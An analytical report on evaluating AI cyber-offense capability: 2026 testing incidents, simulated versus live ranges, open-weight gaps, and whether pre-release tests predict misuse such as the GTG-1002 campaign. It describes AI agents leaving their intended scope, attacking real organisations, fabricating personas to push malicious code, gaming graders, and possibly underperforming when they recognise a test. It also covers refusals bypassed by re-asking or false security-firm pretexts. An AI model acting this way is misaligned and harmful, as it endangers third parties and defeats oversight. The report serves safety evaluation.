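Developers can monitor use of a model only on their own services. If an attacker uses one company's model to find a flaw and another's to write the malware, each company sees only part of the evidence. Anyone can run a copy of an open-weight model on a private computer, where the developer may see nothing and its classifiers, investigations and bans don't apply. Refusal training stays in the copied weights, but users can often remove it easily.

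Some users would not need to remove it. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's tasks, but the evaluators could get past the refusals by asking again a few times. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the joint British and American tests.

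AISI estimated how far open-weight models trail closed ones by finding an older closed model with similar results and counting the months between the two releases. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the longer cyber ranges, it performed like Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the gap for leading open-weight models at 4 to 7 months. For models released between January and September 2025, it had found a gap of 6 to 10 months.

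The lower end of the estimate has better support, because AISI used many more short tasks than ranges. The true gap may be slightly smaller, since AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models. Alexander Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a gap of 6 to 7 months for the newer GLM-5.3, using an index from the research organisation Epoch AI. His measure differs from AISI's, so the two results do not show that the gap has widened. Kimi K3 also fits AISI's estimate. In July it got about as far on "The Last Ones", on average, as Opus 4.6, which was then five months old.

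AISI cautioned that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Kimi K3 completely took over "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, less than four months after Mythos Preview first did so. That is a warning sign, though one success is weak evidence.

The gap makes it more valuable to monitor the leading closed models. If the developer sees how criminals use a new ability, defenders may have several months to prepare before the same ability appears in models that nobody can monitor. This works only if the developer is quick, because a delay of 83 days, as in the Medicare case, would use up about two-thirds of a four-month lead.

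The gap also makes the monitoring figures harder to trust. A criminal who loses an account can move to an open-weight model, and the developer will record a fall in misuse even though the attacks continue. After that, evidence can come only from victims and the specialists who investigate break-ins. They can describe what an attacker did, but they often cannot tell which model the attacker used, if any.

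### Who pays when the test goes wrong

A model that takes over a cyber range damages only machines built for testing. When a model in real use takes over a hospital's network, the hospital pays for the repairs, and its patients may suffer. Neither the hospital nor its patients agreed to take part in the test, and they have no say in when it stops.

Supporters of monitoring can fairly reply that the release causes the harm and monitoring only reveals it. A company that releases a model without monitoring it would do at least as much damage and learn less. This is a strong reason to monitor every hosted model, but it does not justify skipping a realistic test before release, since a cyber range might have revealed the same ability without harming outsiders. The argument for relying on real use is stronger for rare or unforeseen behaviour, which a range would probably miss anyway, and for harms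 small enough to repair.

The Medicare breach was a harm of that kind. Marles called its impact relatively minor. The portal held statistics that researchers use, on an ageing system separate from patients' records. But nobody at OpenAI had chosen a low-risk target, and the model happened to look there while searching for a number.

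## Can a cyberattack test be realistic without doing harm?

A cyber range protects outsiders only if the model stays inside it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Irregular and AISI reported that models had acted against real companies or people during cyber tests. Operational tests are meant to be realistic, but an AI agent with realistic tools and a hard target may start looking for other targets, some of which may be real.

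### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the July break-in resulted from testing on a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which a model has to turn a software flaw into a working attack and retrieve a flag. OpenAI meant to keep the models off the internet, and gave them fewer safeguards than the models its customers use. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage.

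The agents got online anyway, shared information through a channel OpenAI had not provided, and began looking for answers on other companies' services. Starting on 11 July, they broke into Hugging Face's production systems, where they obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, and the company connected the two events the next day.

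The design of the test contributed to the agents' attack on Hugging Face. The benchmark's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before July, some of which may have no known solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Most agents had already found the right flag by cheating, but they wrongly believed the grader also checked how they had found it. They went on attacking Hugging Face for days without improving their scores.

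OpenAI also missed a warning. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the unofficial channel and reaching the internet. The company opened a security incident on 5 July, after the agents' activity had caused an outage. It repaired the affected service and restarted the cyber evaluations without understanding the wider problem. METR and the research group Redwood Research published an outside analysis in August, but according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, which excluded the May warning.

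### Models that were told they were offline

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems, affecting three organisations in all. All six runs were capture-the-flag challenges in an environment supplied by Irregular. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was live because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

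In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it before the registry took it down about an hour later. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

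Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models were acting on false information. That explanation is weakest for Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four runs that its target was real but carried on. Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. The research model behaved best, but Anthropic cautions that three separate accidents are not a controlled comparison.

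Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Even at that rate, a company testing on this scale should expect some breaches, and it may not hear about them from the victims. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions.

The same environment caused trouble for other developers. On 29 July Irregular told OpenAI that one of OpenAI's models had attacked a real website. Here too, the name invented for a challenge matched a real domain, and the environment was connected to the internet by mistake. OpenAI says Irregular also reported related incidents involving other labs. A contractor that works for several developers can repeat one mistake with all of their models, so each developer needs to inspect the contractor's network as well as its challenges. One simple fix is to give invented websites an ending such as .test, which internet standards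 reserve so that it can never belong to a real company.

### AISI's runs on the live internet

AISI had deliberately given the models in its test open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Between 25 and 28 July it carried out 122 runs with seven models on two cyber ranges.

AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press a volunteer maintainer to approve the change. The volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it judged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

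The agents never broke out of AISI's sandbox, and nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe the task had no legitimate solution, but agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. AISI had accepted the risk of open access with weaker models and admits that it did not revisit that decision quickly enough. It had some reason to revisit it, because on 21 July, four days before the runs began, it reported that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat in cyber evaluations, which it defined as taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to reach the goal. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol did so 12.6% of the time.

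| Test | Internet access | Who was affected | How the tester found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Meant to be off | Hugging Face, and OpenAI's own research systems | Security alert on 19 July, after Hugging Face's disclosure |
| Anthropic, from April | Meant to be off, left on by mistake | Three organisations, in 6 of 141,006 runs | Review of old transcripts |
| Irregular, with an OpenAI model | Meant to be off, left on by mistake | At least one real website | Irregular's own investigation |
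| AISI, 25–28 July | On by design | Open-source developers and online services, in 10 of 122 runs | Security alert on 28 July |

### What the accidents did to the evidence

The accidents spoiled some of the measurements. ExploitGym is supposed to test whether one agent can write an exploit, but agents that look up answers and pool their work show a different ability. AISI's runs also affected one another. One agent left accounts and instructions online, which later agents found and used, and GPT-5.6 Sol picked up an access token that another company's model had left in public. A confidence interval for a success rate assumes that each attempt is independent of the others. That assumption can fail on a live network, whereas testers can restore a closed range to its original state before each run.

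The accidents also produced evidence that no cyber range had, because the agents broke into Hugging Face's real systems, where nobody had planted a flaw. This is stronger evidence of ability than a high score on "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated company network. A tester would have needed Hugging Face's permission to gather such evidence deliberately.

The accidents also showed how much the wording of a prompt can matter. A model that believes everything around it is simulated has no reason to hold back, which helps show its full ability but removes a possible safeguard if the environment turns out to be connected to the internet. If it thinks its targets may be real, it may hold back and appear weaker than it is. Testers can partly avoid this dilemma by listing the systems the model may attack. Anthropic thinks clear limits would probably have kept Claude off the internet, but when AISI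 later tried such limits with GPT-6 Astra, they did not always work.

### A simulated supply-chain attack

AISI published that test on 28 September. It had built a simulated internet, with software projects and people to deceive, and placed a pre-release version of Astra in it with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, the model received a summary of earlier failed attempts at its task, then proposed attacking software outside the scope of the test. It wrote malicious code, invented contributors and built trust with harmless changes until a simulated reviewer approved the code. This is a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker compromises a product that the real targets will later install.

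According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-5.5 never completed an attack of this kind that nobody had asked for, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%. If AISI ran Astra and Sol equally often, the percentages imply at least 48 runs each. With 48 runs each, Astra would have completed 14 attacks and Sol 3, a gap that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

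Astra often asked for permission first and got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted that the reply was probably automatic. When AISI rewrote the instructions to allow only the listed local systems, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated outside target.

The simulation produced behaviour much like that of Mythos 5 in July, without putting anyone at risk. AISI could repeat it, change the instructions and compare models under the same conditions. But the simulation could not show how real people would respond. In July a human maintainer rejected the malicious code, while AISI's simulated reviewer approved it, so the 29.2% figure depends partly on how easily that reviewer was fooled. It also reflects both willingness and skill, because a weaker model might attempt the same attack and fail.

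AISI's main concern was that the model might have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave well to pass, or may attack more freely because it thinks nobody can get hurt. AISI concluded from the transcripts and the earlier incidents only that Astra could possibly attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take harmful or unauthorised actions in realistic browsing and office settings. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software security company Socket, quotes OpenAI's finding that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. AISI and OpenAI set different tasks, so both results could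 be accurate. A developer running only its own tests would have thought the problem solved. On 9 September OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that seeing no failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

A simulation also tends to cover failures that its designers already know about. AISI found information from earlier incidents valuable in assessing models, but considers detecting entirely new kinds of failure an open problem. The live runs in July exposed a kind that AISI had not anticipated. Without such accidents, evaluators will need another way to find unexpected failures, such as unscripted red teaming inside the simulation.

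### A harder closed range

AISI's next major range, Zero Energy, suggests how realistic a test can be without an internet connection. It imitates the network of a company that does sensitive research. AISI spent five months building it, with help from the security firm SpecterOps and a design review by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Unlike "The Last Ones", it has strong security controls and no deliberately planted route to the target. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI ran every test with the internet off.

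In results published on 1 December, GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The perfect score of 12 still leaves some uncertainty, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in 12 straight runs about 5% of the time. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. A closed range can apparently be hard enough to separate the leading models and still surprise the people who built it.

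Zero Energy is still easier to attack than a well-run company in several ways. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the range had automated protection on its computers but no security staff, no other response to an intrusion, no real users, no cloud login services and none of the old equipment found on most companies' networks. It adds that AISI turned off one Windows defence because it did not work well inside the virtual machines. Some of the omissions may make the range harder to attack than a real company, since attackers can exploit old equipment and careless users. The National Cyber Security Centre thought the simulated network might be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

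AISI could add most of the missing parts, such as security staff and simulated users, without connecting its tests to the internet. Irregular's FrontierCyber tests are realistic in another way, because models attack real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra found several previously unknown vulnerabilities this way, some in widely used products. Testers who work with real products must therefore be ready to warn the manufacturers and keep the findings secure.

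Zero Energy also had a setup error, which gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. It made the test easier but, with the internet off, harmed nobody. By contrast, the mistake in Irregular's environment let models into real companies.

### Permission to use a live network

US defence testers need a temporary security permission, called an interim authority to test, to run tests in a live environment but not on a closed cyber range. They can also try destructive attacks on emulated networks. Planners therefore choose the test environment separately for each question.

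AI evaluators could copy this rule, but their situation differs in two ways. In a defence test, the official who grants permission is responsible for the network the testers will use. No official can give permission for everyone on the public internet, so an evaluator who gives a model unrestricted internet access has consent for only part of what it can reach. AI evaluators also have to worry, as defence testers usually don't, that the model will look for a way off the range, so they need evidence that the range is closed before the model starts.

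Siddik's *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) makes the second point more generally by treating the test environment as part of the security boundary. He recommends that testers write down the objective and scope, list every tool, credential and route out of the environment, and try those routes themselves before the run. They should also keep full records and decide in advance who can pause the test and who must warn outsiders. The paper is a single-author preprint based on early accounts of the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, so it doesn't prove that the checks work. They are still sensible, and trying the routes out of the environment would probably have exposed the live connection at Irregular.

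Safeguards should also affect how much access a tester allows. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how often its models tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the models ran with ChatGPT's software and instructions. This is OpenAI's own figure for one benchmark, but it suggests that testers could reasonably measure underlying ability, with safeguards off, only on closed ranges, and save any test with outside connections for the version that customers will get.

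### What testers changed

Anthropic made the most abrupt change, stopping all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review. In a post on 30 July, it promised continuous monitoring of test transcripts and stricter checks on contractors, but gave no date for restarting the evaluations. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, also records a temporary halt in training, tighter security rules and organisational changes.

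OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning in all training and evaluation that uses tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have raised an alert more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident. The company is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August, after introducing new security requirements, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

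Irregular paused its evaluations of OpenAI models, added safeguards to the environment and started work on a white paper about running cyber tests safely. OpenAI planned its own review of how outside testers handle internet access, incident reporting and lowered safeguards.

AISI's changes come closest to the defence rule. Its staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default. AISI also said it would add finer network controls, monitoring that can block actions during a test, and checks that the intended solution works. On 1 October it published an update on its security changes and the remaining work. The offline Zero Energy runs fit the new policy.

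These measures address the mistakes of July well, but they may not contain much more capable models. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that tighter sandboxes and monitoring help, but that it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than its builders. Testers therefore have good reason to find out how much a live connection adds to a test.

### How to measure the lost realism

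The 2026 tests don't show whether a cyberattack test can be realistic without doing harm, because they differed in models, tasks, safeguards and instructions all at once. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol completed a supply-chain attack in 6.3% of AISI's simulated runs and in none of its 35 live runs in July. If the simulated rate also applied to live runs, there would still be about a 10% chance of seeing no completed attacks in 35 runs. The two results are compatible, but too weak to show that the simulation was accurate.

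A controlled experiment would give the same models the same goal and token limit on three versions of one network. The first would be fully closed, with the necessary tools already installed. The second would add a simulated internet. The third would have a monitored connection to a few outside services whose owners had agreed to take part. Testers would reset everything between runs, then compare how often the models finished the attack and how often they went out of scope. If the scores were close, evaluators would have little reason to connect their tests to outside services.

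The number of runs needed depends on the smallest difference testers want to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 30% to 60%, they would need about 40 runs on each version. Detecting a rise from 30% to 40% would take about 350. AISI put the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy at $168, so 40 runs would cost roughly $7,000 and 350 roughly $59,000. A government institute or a large developer could afford either.

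AISI could check its simulated internet by running Mythos 5 on a copy of the July task. The model went out of bounds in 9 of 43 live runs. A similar rate in the simulation would suggest that it is a fair substitute for studying this behaviour. A very different rate could mean that the model had noticed the simulation, or that in the live runs it had responded to something the simulation lacked. Later agents in July also used what earlier ones had left behind, so AISI would have to reproduce that or allow for it.

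To measure how much difference real employees and security staff make, a company would have to volunteer its own network. Testers could run the model on a closed copy first, then on the real network with the safeguards on and someone ready to stop it. The company's security team should not know the date in advance.

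## Do test results before release predict what happens after it?

A more realistic test is worth running only if its results match what attackers later do. Psychologists use the term predictive validity for how well a test score forecasts a later outcome, such as how well an entrance exam forecasts students' marks at university. A separate operational test would add little if a developer's early challenges or a closed range already forecast real attacks well, but it is essential if they forecast badly. In US defence, passing the security approval was a poor guide to how well a system would withstand a red team. For AI, the best available check on whether tests forecast real attacks is an espionage campaign from 2025.

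### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group misusing Claude Code, its tool that lets Claude write and run software. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

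The attackers had built a framework that connected Claude to ordinary open-source hacking tools, such as network scanners and password crackers. They told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. People chose the targets. Copies of Claude then looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. Once a person approved, the copies broke in, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by value. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes.

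Anthropic estimates from the pace, volume and pattern of requests that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. This figure does not measure how often the attacks worked, and it probably leaves out the effort of building the framework. People also decided when to move from reconnaissance to attack, when to use stolen passwords and which data to take. They had to check Claude's results too, because it sometimes claimed to have passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery.

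Anthropic did not name the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out on 29 September, two weeks after the attack was detected, so the attackers almost certainly used an earlier model. The most likely candidates are Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, and Opus 4.1, which Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* describes as an updated version of Opus 4.

Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 had done fairly well in tests. Irregular's *From Scripts to Strategy* reports that Opus 4 solved 31 of 48 hacking challenges and Sonnet 4 solved 25, in a joint assessment whose results went into Anthropic's system card. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* described significant progress in finding flaws and carrying out multi-step attacks, but it also noted an important limit, that the models struggled to keep to a long plan when they met unexpected obstacles.

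This forecast was half right. The models could do the individual jobs, and the attackers used a software framework to make up for much of what the models lacked. According to Anthropic, the framework kept track of each attack, moved it from one phase to the next and combined the results of many sessions. It is less clear who did the planning. Anthropic writes that the framework used Claude to split attacks into smaller tasks, while MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues attackers' methods, writes that the operators split them. If Claude did the planning, the July assessment underrated it. If the operators and their software did, the assessment was right about the model but still a poor guide to the threat.

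Anthropic's assessment of its next model, Sonnet 4.5, is harder to reconcile with the campaign. The system card reported better scores than before across the board, but red teamers thought the model could not carry out mostly autonomous or advanced cyber operations. An older model had just done most of the work in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. These statements can both be true if "mostly autonomous" excludes attacks that people approve at each stage, and "advanced" excludes attacks that rely on standard tools. Even so, the campaign would have surprised a security manager who had read the card.

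A capability threshold would not have settled the matter. Anthropic's policy, as quoted in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), was to watch for the ability to enhance or automate "sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Stealing secrets is arguably not destructive, so evaluators could have placed the model below this threshold before release and defended that judgment afterwards.

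Some people doubted Anthropic's account, including the Meta expert mentioned in the IBTimes UK headline *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*. Caution is reasonable because Anthropic named no victims and published no technical indicators, such as network addresses, that other security teams could use to look for the same attackers. It was the only source for what Claude did, and it used the report to recommend AI for cyber defence, which it sells. A sceptic could add that standard scanners are easy to run, so the campaign may be better evidence of weak defences than of strong AI. These objections don't suggest that Anthropic invented the campaign, but the case for a failed forecast depends heavily on the 80 to 90% figure, which outsiders cannot check.

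Later data from Anthropic support the idea that the framework mattered more than any single skill. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) scored the risk posed by 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. GTG-1002 got the maximum score of 100, although it used only 30 catalogued techniques and dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many. Across all the accounts, the number of techniques had a correlation of only 0.27 with the risk score. A test suite that scores a model skill by skill could therefore miss what made this group dangerous. The evidence is only suggestive, because Anthropic designed the score and chose accounts it knew a lot about.

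### Verdicts and field evidence in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cyber operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a lone French-speaking activist used Claude against 42 targets, including political parties and media organisations, and broke into at least 14. The activist used Claude to develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and the attack worked on at least four sites. In another, a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about 50 organisations and ran research into new software flaws that continued while the group's members were away.

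Nobody outside Anthropic can match these cases to a particular verdict, because the company named only the model families (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus), and versions within a family can differ greatly. On AISI's range "The Last Ones", Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten attempts. Opus 5 finished eight of ten, according to *It was in the system card*, a personal blog post that quotes AISI's findings. An "Opus" case from August 2026 could involve either model. The outcomes are also different, since the activist's 14 successes were break-ins, whereas the range gives the model access at the start and counts complete takeovers.

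Mythos 5 offers a closer match. In findings published on 24 July, AISI judged Opus 5 capable of attacking small, weakly secured company networks once it had access, and found that Mythos 5 performed about as well. In AISI's live internet runs, which began the next day, Mythos 5 repeatedly acted outside its task. The findings correctly implied that the model was skilled enough to be dangerous, but they did not predict that it would invent people to press a volunteer into accepting malicious code, because the range tested whether a model could take over its assigned network, not whether it would stay there.

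*It was in the system card* argues that nothing was missed, because the measurements were correct and public, but that nobody used them to decide how to contain the models during testing. This criticism is fair where skill is concerned. On this view, a better forecast would have changed little unless somebody had been required to act on it.

Preventing misuse can also make a forecast look wrong. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable and Mythos, its most capable models, and says their safeguards greatly reduce their ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. If a high test score leads a company to add safeguards and restrict access, little misuse may follow even though the model is no less capable than the test suggested. Comparisons of scores with later harm therefore have to account for who could use the model and under what limits.

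### Why a test can mislead

Saturated benchmarks are the simplest problem. *Section 3*, an online summary of the system card for Mythos Preview, gives first-attempt results on 35 challenges from Cybench, a public benchmark. Opus 4.5 scored 89%, and both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview scored 100%. These scores therefore did not indicate that only Mythos Preview would finish "The Last Ones".

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains why a low score can also mislead. Evaluators who call a model safe because it failed their tests assume that they thought of every relevant threat and drew out the model's full ability. They also assume that a model must be able to pass the test tasks to do the dangerous thing. GTG-1002 is a counterexample to that last assumption, because a model that loses track of a long plan can still take part in a long attack if software or people keep the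 plan for it. The remedy for weak elicitation is to give testers the kind of framework a well-funded attacker would build and as much time as possible to improve it.

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify these assumptions, and halt development when they cannot justify them. They also believe many of the assumptions cannot currently be justified, so the rule would stop a great deal of work. Disclosure alone would be far less burdensome. A developer could state what framework its testers used, what they assumed attackers would lack and how long they spent testing.

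#### Models that recognise a test

AISI's main concern about its simulated internet was test awareness, a model's ability to notice that it is being evaluated. Test awareness can change how a model behaves, and if the model underperforms on purpose as a result, its score will be falsely low.

The GTG-1002 case suggests that test awareness may matter less for misuse than it first appears. The attackers persuaded Claude that a real operation was a security test. A model that cooperates fully in an evaluation because it thinks the exercise is legitimate is in much the same position, so the evaluation may be a fair guide to how much help a criminal could get from the model.

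The problem is more serious when evaluators want to know what a model will do unprompted, such as whether it will leave its assigned network. The model's belief about its situation is then part of what they are trying to measure, and a simulation may change that belief. Barnett and Thiergart draw a similar distinction for elicitation. They think evaluators may be able to justify claims about misuse by giving testers more access than the public has, but they see no clear way to justify claims about models acting on their own.

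To check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, evaluators can run the same task twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once with more realistic details, such as old emails and untidy files. A large difference in success or in out-of-scope actions would show that the setting affects the results. Similar results would be less conclusive, because the model might have recognised both versions as tests. Evaluators can also read the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, or train it further on similar tasks. A large, sudden improvement after a little training may mean the model had been holding back.

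#### Opponents and other conditions

Results also depend on whether anyone is defending the target. In October 2025, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (*Cybersecurity AI*) ran 23 matches between teams of AI agents on a commercial hacking platform. Each team had 15 minutes to protect a vulnerable machine and attack the other team's identical one. On each team, one agent attacked while another defended, and all the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.

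| What counted as success | Teams that succeeded, out of 46 | Difference from breaking in |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into the opponent's machine | 13 (28.3%) | – |
| Patching at least one flaw | 25 (54.3%) | Significant (p = 0.02) |
| Patching, with all services kept available | 11 (23.9%) | Not significant (p = 0.81) |
| Patching, services available and no intrusion | 7 (15.2%) | Not significant (p = 0.21) |

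The defending agents seemed to have a clear advantage until the researchers required them to keep the machine working. They often broke a service by changing settings unrelated to the flaw. A company would not accept such a patch, so the stricter measure is more relevant to real defence.

The study does not show that attack and defence are equally hard. With 46 teams, its results are compatible with break-ins being anywhere from 14 percentage points less common to 22 points more common than successful patches that kept services running. The agents sometimes needed human help, and 15 minutes is short for a full attack. The two lead researchers also work for Alias Robotics, which makes the agent software, and the paper urges defenders to adopt such tools.

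It is still useful for judging attack tests, which rarely impose a comparable condition. AISI's "The Last Ones", for example, has no penalty for setting off alarms. If an attack counted only when nobody noticed it, the success rate might fall as sharply as the patching rate did. Sonnet 4's results are consistent with this. It solved about half of Irregular's challenges, but only one of the 46 teams in the matches gained full control of the opposing machine. Harder machines or the short time limit could explain part of that gap.

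#### What the scorer counts

Evaluators can get very different results from the same runs by changing the scoring rule. METR's June 2026 estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol are an example, although they concern general software tasks, not cyberattacks. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled person) that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated in some runs. Counting those runs as failures gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and an intermediate treatment gave 71 hours. METR does not regard the estimates as robust.

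The right rule depends on how the model cheated. A model that reaches the target by a route the designers forgot has shown a real skill, since an attacker would use that route too. A model that reads the hidden flag from the scoring software has shown that it can beat the scorer, which may not help it break into a company. Testers should publish the success rate under each rule and describe the cheating, so readers can choose the figure that fits their question.

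### When a developer and an outside body test the same model

When a developer and an outside tester get different results, at least one of those results does not carry over to other conditions, but even matching results do not prove that either tester is right about real use. The cases below vary a good deal in how independent the two tests were.

| Model | Developer's result | Outside result | Did they agree? |
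|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 31 and 25 of 48 challenges | The same scores, from a joint assessment with Irregular | Yes, but it was one set of tests |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI's card gives 1 success in 10 on AISI's range | AISI's post gives 3 in 10 | Close enough for chance to explain |
| Beam | Reflection rated its cyber risk "Limited" | Irregular found no material change in the threat | Yes, but Irregular wrote the challenges for both |
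| Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview | Both 100% on Cybench | 0 and 3 of 10 on AISI's range | The benchmark could not separate them |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI found that Sol exceeded its authorised target in 48% of runs and Astra in none | AISI saw unrequested supply-chain attacks in 6.3% of Sol's runs and 29.2% of Astra's | No, the order was reversed |

Developers and outside bodies agreed most clearly when they shared tasks, so their agreement is weak evidence. They disagreed most sharply when OpenAI and AISI each designed their own test of whether models stay within bounds. This suggests that a developer's results on conduct carry over less well than its results on skill, though five cases are too few to establish a pattern. For a fair comparison, the developer and the outside body would have to test the same checkpoint with the same safeguards, without seeing each other's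 tasks.

### Records that would let prediction be measured

A campaign can be used to check a forecast only if somebody records the details that connect it to a test. Anthropic published more about GTG-1002 than companies usually do, but its account lacks several of those details.

| Detail | Why it matters | Published for GTG-1002? |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Links the attack to a particular evaluation | No, only the product, Claude Code |
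| Framework and tools | Shows whether testers used anything similar | In outline |
| Safeguards and how attackers got past them | Shows which score was relevant | Partly: role-play and small, innocent-looking tasks |
| Human share of the work | Separates the model's ability from the operators' | Yes, as an estimate |
| Attempts and successes | Gives a success rate to compare with a range | Roughly: about 30 targets and "a handful" of successes |
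| Targets' defences | Shows whether the range was too easy | No |
| Tokens used or money spent | Shows whether testers stopped too early | No |

Existing catalogues cover only part of what a shared incident record would need. Guru and colleagues matched nearly 14,000 observations of malicious activity to MITRE's ATT&CK framework, but found it had no category for an AI directing an attack from one stage to the next.

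The forecast also has to be made before release. For example, a developer could publish the probability that, within six months of a model's release, somebody will use that version to break into at least five organisations with people doing less than a fifth of the work. Afterwards, anyone could calculate the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 10% scores 0.81 and a forecast of 70% scores 0.09. One score proves little, but the average over 20 or 30 forecasts would show whether a developer's evaluations had any predictive value. Barnett and Thiergart noted in 2024 that no such track records existed.

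Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, found that many companies' cyber thresholds rest on capability benchmarks alone and have little connection to evidence of harm. They propose using a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked causes and effects in which each link has a probability that is updated as field evidence arrives.

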